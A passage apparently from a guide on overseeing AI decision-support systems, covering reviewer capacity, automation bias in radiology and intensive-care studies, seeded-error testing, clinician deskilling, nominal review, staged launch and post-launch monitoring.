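The company should set the minimum in money rather than as a percentage, because a 5% change is two units for a product that sells 40 a month and 2,000 units for one that sells 40,000. The company should also apply the minimum to the combined effect of related changes, because a 2% increase in each of 300 shops adds up to a large order.

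When planners raise the software's forecast, the company can use past results to decide how much of the increase to apply. If past increases averaged 200 units, but demand in those cases exceeded the software's forecast by an average of only 120, the company could apply 60% of each new increase. Planners who learn about this rule may ask for larger increases, so the company would need to recalculate the percentage regularly.

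Some forecast increases that look optimistic are deliberate, because running out of stock can cost more than holding too much. A company that wants extra stock for this reason should record it separately as safety stock. If planners hide it in the forecast, the people who place orders may add their own on top, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was accurate.

Sales records can also make a bad cut to a forecast look good. Suppose 120 customers want a product, but a planner lowers the forecast from 120 to 80 and the shop stocks 80. It sells all 80, so the lower forecast seems exactly right. Bail decisions have a similar problem, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Here, the company can partly correct for lost sales by marking the days when stock ran out and either leaving them out of the comparison or estimating how much more would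 have sold.

The 2009 results do not justify making changes larger. Planners probably made large changes when they had strong information, such as a confirmed promotion, and the information, not the size of the change, improved the forecasts. If a planner has only a vague reason for a 3% increase, raising it to 15% just makes the error larger when the guess is wrong.

The best minimum also depends on the forecasting model. A machine-learning forecast may already include the effects of prices, promotions and the weather, so planners have less to add than they would to a forecast based only on past sales. If a planner raises the forecast for a promotion that the model has already included, the company counts the extra demand twice. The screen should therefore list the events included in each forecast. Before enforcing a minimum, the company can remove all changes below it from last year's records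 and check whether the forecasts would have been more accurate. It should repeat this test whenever it replaces the model.

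## Giving reviewers the time and skill to catch errors

Every check described so far takes someone's time. If a service produces 400 outputs a day and has three reviewers with six usable hours each, they have 2.7 minutes per output. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the team can check 135 outputs, about a third of the total. Checking all 400 would take nine reviewers.

If the service holds back the unchecked cases, it has a backlog of 1,325 after five days, nearly ten days' work. If it releases them and picks the 135 cases to check at random, reviewers who catch 75% of errors in a proper check will catch only about 25% of all errors. Rushing through all 400 does better only if a 2.7-minute check catches more than a quarter of the errors. The team can instead start with the outputs that have the lowest model confidence. In the earlier example, a fifth of the cases contained 80% of the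 errors. If that holds here, the same reviewers will catch about 63% of all errors in the same hours.

Some evidence suggests that giving reviewers less time per case weakens review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Better tools can make checks faster, but they don't necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done to help them find mistakes. With a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A team short of time would still benefit, because it could check more cases with about the same accuracy,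 but its reviewers' greater confidence would not be good evidence that they were missing fewer errors.

### Whether a more accurate model relieves the reviewers

In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that better models cannot solve the capacity problem because the law holds people responsible for a model's errors, human attention has a biological limit, and commercial pressure will push the volume of AI output far past that limit. Naito concludes that review must then become a formality, and that the only way to reduce the losses is to restrict the output.

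*Flow-by-Flow*, a later paper by Naito, makes a more careful version of the case. If V is the number of outputs, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time, proper review requires:

V × L ≤ C

If the workload V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the staff delays this by 2.6 years.

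According to the paper, greater accuracy does little to reduce L, because reviewers do more than judge whether an output is right. They also have to work out what kind of statement it is (a fact, an inference or an opinion, for example) and act on their judgement, perhaps by writing a reasoned rejection. Those tasks take just as long when outputs are more accurate. Judging may get quicker, but largely because people check less carefully when errors are rare.

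Suppose the service in the example halves its model's error rate from 6% to 3%, and the volume doubles to 800 outputs a day. The model still makes 24 errors a day, but the three reviewers can now check only 17% of the cases. If they choose cases at random, they catch about three errors instead of six, so 21 get through instead of 18, even though each output is less likely to be wrong.

Whether volume grows like this depends on who controls it. Anyone can file a patent application, and in December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A screening programme decides how many women to invite, and a better model does not change that number. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. A benefits agency that issues its own accusations also controls the volume,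 so it can stop when its investigators cannot take more cases.

The weaker premise is that a person must review every output. The MASAI trial cut the reading workload by 44% by giving most examinations one reader instead of two, which reduces L without hiring anyone. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that if software decides what people can skip, someone must check the software. But people can do that with a random sample of nearly constant size, since 500 checks estimate an error rate about as precisely for a million outputs as for 10,000. Sampling does not correct errors outside the sample, so Naito's argument remains strong where volume is open-ended, a single error can do irreversible harm, and no score separates the risky outputs from the safe ones.

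### What radiologists miss when the advice is wrong

Even reviewers with enough time may follow a wrong output. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The numbers of readers in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

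| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which is more than twice as high for very experienced readers as for inexperienced ones. The wrong-override rate is similar in all three groups, at 18% to 20%. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests.

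The problem is probably smaller in a real clinic than in this experiment, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a working system's would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also did not rate the same mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many they would have got right alone.

Two smaller studies include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against false alarms.

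Experience may help less when the software misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten people who read mammograms for the NHS. Each read the same 60 cases twice, once alone and once with an AI marking suspicious areas. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Teaching AI literacy to staff may not be enough either. Sánchez also discusses a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on it. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

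### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did much better in a realistic simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. Two of the six recommendations were for dangerously high or low doses.

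The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Adding the cases where they asked for a senior opinion raises this to 92%. When the nurse tried to change their minds with scripted arguments, only 5% of the attempts succeeded.

Several features of the set-up made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had already settled on doses of their own, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient. The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They probably recognised a bad dose from what they already knew. A moderately wrong dose might not have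 stood out as much.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If all of those rejections were mistakes, their review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 26% of the time. That assumption is too harsh, because the best dose for a patient with sepsis is often unknown and the doctor's own choice may be just as safe. The threshold also drops to about 3.4% if an unsafe dose is ten times as bad as a needless rejection.

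Much of the extra protection came from asking for help. Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and stopped or escalated about as many unsafe doses as more experienced doctors, who asked 28% of the time. A hospital gets this benefit only if a senior doctor is free to answer, so it has to count that doctor's time in its review capacity.

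### Why people miss rare errors

In both the mammography experiment and the simulation, about a third of the recommendations were wrong. Errors in practice are usually much rarer, which makes them harder to catch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, is the classic demonstration. Participants looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to checking luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

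The tools were no harder to see in the last condition. People who almost never find anything learn to give up sooner and answer "nothing there" more quickly. Some also press the wrong key out of habit. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that participants often noticed the rare target just after responding, and corrected themselves if the software let them. Later work with more difficult pictures found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button is still worth including because it is easy to add.

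This is a reason to expect the catch rate to fall after a model improves, like the assumed drop from 50% to 30% in the worked example. A service also cannot assume that a catch rate measured in an experiment with many planted errors will hold in ordinary work, where the same reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors.

Airports deal with rare targets by adding artificial ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The software reveals that the threat was artificial if the screener flags it, and reports the miss if they don't. The airport learns how many of these threats its staff catch, and screeners, who may never see a real bomb in their careers, get regular practice and feedback.

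A decision-support service can do the same with seeded cases. If its model is wrong 1% of the time, a team that checks 135 cases a day sees one or two errors. Replacing seven of those cases with seeded errors raises the share of cases with an error to about one in 16. The team then checks seven fewer real cases, so if it used to catch 50% of errors, it must now catch about 53% to find as many real ones as before. The visual-search results suggest that a larger rise is possible, but they may not carry over from pictures of tools to benefit claims. The software must also remove each seeded error before anyone can act on it, because a fake tumour left in a real patient's record would be worse than most of the errors that seeding is meant to prevent.

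### What vigilance costs

Reviewers also have less reason to look for errors when errors are rare, so keeping them vigilant costs more as a model improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a rational manager may then delay adopting the better model, skip review and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable model because it keeps people engaged.

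An experiment with recruiters gives some support to the last possibility. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters who knew their AI was about 75% accurate did better than those who knew theirs was about 85% accurate. The first group spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with the more accurate AI worked faster and delegated more.

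Buying a worse model would be a strange remedy, because its errors are real and reviewers will miss some of them. Seeded cases can keep reviewers equally alert without harming anyone. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* shows why they are also much cheaper than paying for accuracy. In its simplest model, a reviewer who catches a share e of the errors bears a cost of e²/2 per case. A bonus R for every correct result rewards effort only when the model is wrong, which happens with probability p. If the service instead seeds a share ρ of the cases and pays a bonus b for each seeded error caught, effort pays off with probability ρ. The reviewer's best choices are then:

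with an accuracy bonus: e = p·R

with a bonus for seeded errors: e = ρ·b

To get reviewers to catch half the errors, the accuracy bonus must be about 8 units if the model errs on 6% of cases and 50 units if it errs on 1%. With 5% seeded cases, a bonus of 10 units is enough at either error rate. Reviewers also earn the accuracy bonus on nearly every case, including the many the model got right by itself, so at a 1% error rate it costs about 50 units per case, compared with 0.25 for the seeded scheme.

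The gap is so large partly because the model accounts only for money. Many radiologists would check carefully without a bonus, and many employers could not offer one. The scheme also fails if reviewers learn to recognise the seeded cases and check only those carefully. The paper suggests reusing real errors that staff have already corrected, since these look like the machine-learning model's natural mistakes.

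Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that reviewers find it less tiring to stay alert when they know where a model is likely to fail. A model that is excellent on most cases but known to be weak on a few recognisable types may therefore be safer to supervise than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

### Detection without AI after regular use

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

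Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

The study was not randomised, so the fall might have another cause. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

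Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish lost skill from reallocated skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply published in the same journal as the study. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may put more attention into exposing every part of the bowel. In their view, this shift is harmful only if the hospital fails to maintain the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular "AI-off" practice and separate records of performance with and without AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite evidence that endoscopists' eyes travel less over the image when AI is running, as if they were waiting for a mark to appear. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that if AI does erode unaided skill, trials that compare doctors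 with and without it may overstate its benefit.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

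| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted or modelled odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Both confidence intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a fall of that size is unlikely to have happened in Norway, though a smaller one could have. The two studies also measured different things. In one of the large trials that Sánchez reviews, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors lose skill at tasks where the software does most of the work, the Norwegian measure would miss part of the loss. Most of the doctors also used AI for a fairly short period, around 100 colonoscopies.

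Even if the Polish result is right, hospitals may still detect more adenomas with AI than without it. In one trial, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1%. If having AI available raises detection by about nine points when it is on and lowers it by six points when it is off, it increases overall detection as long as doctors use it in more than about 40% of colonoscopies. The loss would matter more during a long outage, or if the software had started to miss growths unnoticed. A hospital can prepare for both by having its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and tracking those results separately.

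### When review becomes nominal

A service can have a person sign off every output even when its reviewers have too little time, skill and incentive to catch errors. Review is nominal when it takes place on paper but seldom corrects a wrong output. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls this "compliance theatre" and argues that rules such as the EU AI Act can make intervention possible but cannot ensure that the person in charge knows when to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says effective oversight depends on detectable errors, overseers who can identify them, and interventions that work. A reviewer's signature does not show that any of these conditions has been met.

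Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. This promise makes the algorithm easier to adopt, even though the official may be unable to spot its errors. If someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

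Green would require an agency to do two things before adopting an algorithm: justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the algorithm was adopted.

Michigan's fraud cases fit this critique well, since the agency later reversed 44% of the unappealed findings that investigators had handled. The child-protection studies do not fit it, because workers in Allegheny County investigated many reports whose risk the software had understated, and teams in Colorado seem to have used their discretion to protect children. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. But this variation strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because an agency cannot know in advance which kind of reviewers it has.

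The override rate reveals little about how well human oversight works. Critics of oversight often point to how rarely officials depart from an algorithm's advice, but officials may have little reason to if the model is good. Frequent overrides aren't reassuring either. The bail judges described earlier overrode 18% of recommendations, and an estimated 90% of those judges did worse than the algorithm. Two hypothetical services illustrate the problem.

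| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 1% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 8% |
| Wrong-override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of outputs overridden | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Final error rate | 0.4% | 9.4% |

Reviewers in services A and B both accept 99% of outputs. In service A they correct most of a good model's few errors, while in service B they approve nearly everything a poor model produces. The services differ in their catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. A service can measure this by adding cases with known errors, without waiting for real errors to come to light. Out of 100 such seeded errors, reviewers would catch about 80 in service A and 8 in service B. The seeded errors have to be about as hard to spot as the model's own. The service must also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a team could otherwise get a perfect catch rate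 by rejecting everything.

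## Testing the workflow before and after launch

A test with seeded errors measures how well reviewers check one set of cases. It does not show whether data will arrive on time, whether staff can cope with the full volume or whether patients will be better off. A service needs other tests for those questions, and it should start with the ones that put nobody at risk.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reason to stop |
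|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Missing or late data, the number of flags, model errors on current cases | How reviewers respond to the output | Flags or missing inputs outside a preset range |
| Seeded cases | Catch rate and wrong-override rate | Benefit to real patients or clients | Review adds more harm than it removes |
| Limited release | Delays, workarounds, unresolved warnings | Rare harms | A growing backlog, or a serious error that passed review |
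| Comparison of workflows | Whether the new workflow caused a change | Effects that take years to appear | Worse outcomes than under the old workflow |
| Full use | Rare faults, results in smaller groups | What would have happened without the model | Any preset limit for a pause |
| Continued audit | Gradual decline in the model or in reviewers' skill | Sudden faults between audits | A catch rate clearly below the one at launch |

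The service should write down its stopping limits before each stage and name someone who can enforce them, because a team that has spent a year preparing a launch will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### Google's model in the background of NHS screening

Google's mammography model shows what shadow mode can add to a test on past data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* begins with a test on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, most from 2015 and 2016. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. With these cancers included, the model had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. When the researchers counted only the cancers that screening had found at the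 time, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%. A comparison of two products should therefore take into account how long each study followed its patients.

From November 2023 to February 2024, the model ran in shadow mode at 12 sites belonging to two services. After about two weeks, it had marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers had marked 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the model to exceed the first reader's recall rate by at most two percentage points, so they reset its thresholds. The gap fell to 2.0 points at the first service but was still 5.3 points at the second, so by the researchers' target the second service was not ready for live use.

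In both phases, the model still had about a 98% chance of scoring a breast with cancer above a healthy one. But the original thresholds came from images about eight years old, and since then the services had introduced newer machines and the human readers had become more selective. In the older data, the model had already marked for recall 10.9% of women screened on one newer type of machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. A test that measured only how well the model ranked cases would have missed the problem.

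Within two weeks, the researchers could tell from recall rates that the threshold was badly set, but they would have to wait for interval cancers to learn how many cancers the new threshold misses. The study also found that the national screening software could not automatically record the model's results and required a reason for every recall, which the model did not provide. Because the readers never saw the model's output, the study could not show how they would have responded to it.

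*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials and no formal guidelines for running them. The trials overwhelmingly reported accuracy and similar statistics. A service should also record how many cases never reach the model. In GEMINI, a software fault kept 29% of women's images from the model. The service can collect a baseline for reviewers too, as Penda did by using shadow mode to count the alerts that clinicians without AI Consult would have seen.

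Once the service has the right answers for the shadow-mode cases, it can reuse the model's mistakes as seeded errors in the next stage.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Count the seeded errors that reviewers correct | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Wrong-override rate | Count the correct outputs that reviewers change to a wrong decision | It needs many cases with confirmed answers |
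| Review time | Log when reviewers open and finish each case | An average can hide rushed reviews at the end of a shift |
| Delay | Measure the time from output to action | A short median can hide a few dangerous waits |
| Unresolved warnings | Count those still open after a set time | Staff may close a warning without treating the patient |
| Results by group | Repeat the other measures for each group of patients or clients | Small groups take a long time to yield a clear answer |
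| Final outcomes | Follow health records, appeals or sales | They arrive late, and some decisions prevent anyone from observing them |

Published research seldom covers this range. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 32 reported only technical performance, and four gave override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a project that monitored software for writing medical notes over 8,527 visits and measured clinicians' burnout and time spent on notes, but not whether the notes were accurate.

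A stable override rate is weak evidence that a model is still working. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after launch. Two of them kept logs of how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. In both, the risk estimates became less reliable, but the decline had no clear association with changes in those logs.

### How many cases are enough

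Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors. If c is the catch rate and n the number of seeded errors, the margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

The margin here is about nine percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. Halving the margin requires four times as many seeded errors. The first 100 take about three weeks at seven a day, the rate in the earlier example.

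The service should not rank its staff on these results, because each reviewer sees too few errors. If each of five reviewers sees 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of one who catches 14 is about 48% to 85%. Comparing two workflows takes many more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the service needs about 360 seeded errors in each workflow. At a total of seven per working day, that takes nearly five months.

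The wrong-override rate needs a large sample because small differences in it can determine whether review reduces errors. If reviewers wrongly change 10 of 500 correct outputs, the estimated rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. With a catch rate of 50%, review breaks even at a model error rate somewhere between 2.2% and 6.7%. A service whose model errs on 6% of cases could not be sure that review reduces its errors.

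A trial with no harmful events can still miss rare harms. If the true rate of harmful events is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − p)^1,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a trial with no harmful events in 1,000 cases is still compatible with a rate that high. At that rate, a service with 100,000 cases a year could have about 300 harmful events annually. When no events occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an event. If staff notice only half of all harmful events, twice as many cases are needed.

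Checking results by group can take longer still. The researchers who tested Google's model estimate that they would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. The live phase found 73 cancers in total. A monthly comparison would mostly show chance variation, so the researchers propose pooling results over rolling periods and collecting better data on ethnicity.

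### Right diagnoses reached through unsafe decisions

Even a large sample can give false reassurance if the service checks only the final answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases step by step. At each step, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests and treatments and advise whether to discharge the patient. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm, and senior physicians settled large disagreements.

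The cases included 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital. When the systems reached an acceptable final diagnosis in these cases, they had still made at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm 55.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The share was 76.2% for admissions to an American hospital and 39.6% for shorter written cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action, such as a treatment.

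No patient received these recommendations, so the study measures only the harm that clinicians thought could follow. Clinicians also disagreed a great deal about what counts as harmful. The share of patients affected also depends on the length of the stay. Between 23% and 29% of decisions in the Chinese cases were potentially unsafe, but each admission had nearly five decision points, so many patients would have encountered at least one potentially unsafe decision.

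Chen and colleagues then tested what happened after a correction. In 150 cases, they responded to the system's first error with either a bare instruction to reconsider or a structured correction, which explained the problem and gave a corrected action. The bare instruction resolved 24.8% of the errors, and the structured correction resolved 73.6%. But new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problems appeared within the next two steps after 30.2% of the structured corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept relying on a correction after new evidence had made it out of date.

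Explaining the error was still much better than just rejecting the output. Structured corrections resolved the error in 73.6% of cases, but only 39.6% led to a sound decision with no new unsafe problem in the next two steps, so a service that counted each resolved error as a success would overstate its success rate. If a system makes a series of decisions, testers should seed errors in the middle of the series and follow each case for several steps after the reviewer intervenes.

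Using another model for this checking would be cheaper, but the model would need to be calibrated against people. In the same study, a language model rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the clinicians' ratings, so an alarm based on the model's ratings alone would go off far too often.

### Limited release and a fair comparison

A limited release, at one clinic or for one type of case, is the first time the output affects real decisions. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends using this stage to test how alerts reach staff, what happens when the system fails, why clinicians override it and whether it changes decisions as intended. The service should also rehearse an outage. *From compute to care* describes a hospital early-warning system whose developers prepared a plan for working without the system. They also found unexpected problems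 with the model and its data during silent testing and a phased launch.

The first sites often have enthusiastic staff who volunteered, so good results there may not carry over to other sites. A before-and-after comparison is unreliable because a quiet winter or a new manager can change the results as much as the software does. Random assignment addresses both problems if the service includes ordinary sites and runs the old and new workflows at the same time.

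Assigning individual cases at random gives the most information for a given number of cases, but a reviewer who sees the output on some cases may learn from it and change how they judge the rest. Assigning whole clinics avoids most of this, although it requires more cases because patients at one clinic tend to have similar results. With k cases per clinic and a correlation of ρ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of:

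1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 20 clinics, 500 cases each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about six. The 10,000 cases then provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones.

A service deciding between a better model and a tighter workflow can test both in the same trial. It randomly assigns each clinic to one of four groups: neither change, the new model only, the new workflow only, or both. Every clinic contributes to both comparisons, and the group with both changes shows whether the new workflow is more or less useful with the new model.

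Trials that measure what happens to patients remain rare. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the American regulator had cleared by December 2025, and found studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only three. Clearance is therefore a poor substitute for a service's own comparison.

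### Signs of decline after launch

Kopanitsa's four systems, all at one large health care organisation, show why testing has to continue after launch. Their performance declined even though the developers changed neither the models nor the thresholds. For a system that predicts sepsis, the chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it was 80% before launch, 79% in the first six months and 75% after that. Its calibration slope fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope of 1 means the differences between patients' predicted risks are about the right size, and a lower slope means the model exaggerates them. Alert thresholds then no longer correspond to the intended levels of risk.

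The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. For example, recent vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the sepsis model ran. A service can count missing inputs the same day, whereas confirming a case of sepsis took 3 to 14 days and confirming a specialist diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. The study can't prove that missing data caused the decline, and the pattern was less clear for a system based on medical images, whose ranking ability also fell early. Still, missing inputs take little effort to monitor and are usually worth fixing.

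Counting the model's flags each week can quickly reveal some faults. If a service examines 1,000 women a week and its model usually flags 10%, chance alone will rarely take the count below 70 or above 130. Real weeks vary more than this, as Google's researchers found, so the service should set its limits using data from the shadow period. A rise in missed cancers from one to two per 1,000 would not show up in these counts.

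A successful warning system can also appear to get worse. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of deterioration, and staff treat them in time to prevent half of the expected cases. Only 15 deteriorate, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. If the developer retrains the model on these results, it may rate such patients as safe and stop warning staff about them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that monitoring which accounts for this effect can avoid harmful retraining. Such monitoring requires the service to record which patients staff treated because of a warning.

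### Who watches for faults across cases

Some faults, such as a doubling of flags on one type of machine, cannot be seen in a single case, so someone with the power to act has to review many cases together. In a radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives this job to senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers, who can restrict or suspend the software or require an update. It also warns that summary figures can hide clinically important errors, so the group should read individual cases too.

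A developer with many customers can notice that a fault affects every site using a certain scanner, but only the service knows how long patients waited and whether staff acted. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track the model's performance and adopting organisations to check the safety of the workflow. It considers complaints and reports of serious incidents insufficient by themselves. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends settling who does what in the purchase contract. The contract should also let the service see the version history and its own logs, or the service may be unable to investigate a fault.

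Clinicians seem to have little formal role in monitoring these systems after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system. Yesil does not name the review, and some projects may have had unreported arrangements. Similarly, Evans (2026) found that none of 32 published frameworks for developing and evaluating such systems suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

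This leaves out the people most likely to notice that a warning arrives after the patient has gone home. A service could give a few reviewers paid time each month to examine seeded errors that their colleagues missed, a random sample of cleared cases and any complaints. They should report to someone who can pause the system without asking the team that bought it.

### Retesting after an update

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each model update as a controlled change, with a recorded version, criteria agreed beforehand, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. The service should apply the same rule to new thresholds, scanners, record systems and screen layouts, because any of these can change the output or how reviewers respond to it.

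The first step is to run the old and new models on the same stored cases and look for cases that only the new model gets wrong, since reviewers may still trust the model there. The service should tell reviewers about these cases and test the reviewers again before launch.

The new version should then run in shadow mode beside the old one, because stored cases may not reflect current equipment. Meanwhile, the service needs a new set of seeded errors based on the new model's mistakes, because reviewers who have spent a year catching the old errors might do well on the old test and still miss the new ones. If reviewers catch an acceptable share of the new errors, the service can release the update at a few sites and keep the old version ready.

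Smaller changes may not need every step. A new threshold leaves the scores unchanged, so the service can use stored scores to calculate how many cases will change category. It should still check whether reviewers can handle the extra work and whether the additional flags are harder to judge. If a change only moves a warning elsewhere on the screen, the service needs to test it with reviewers but doesn't need to retest the model.
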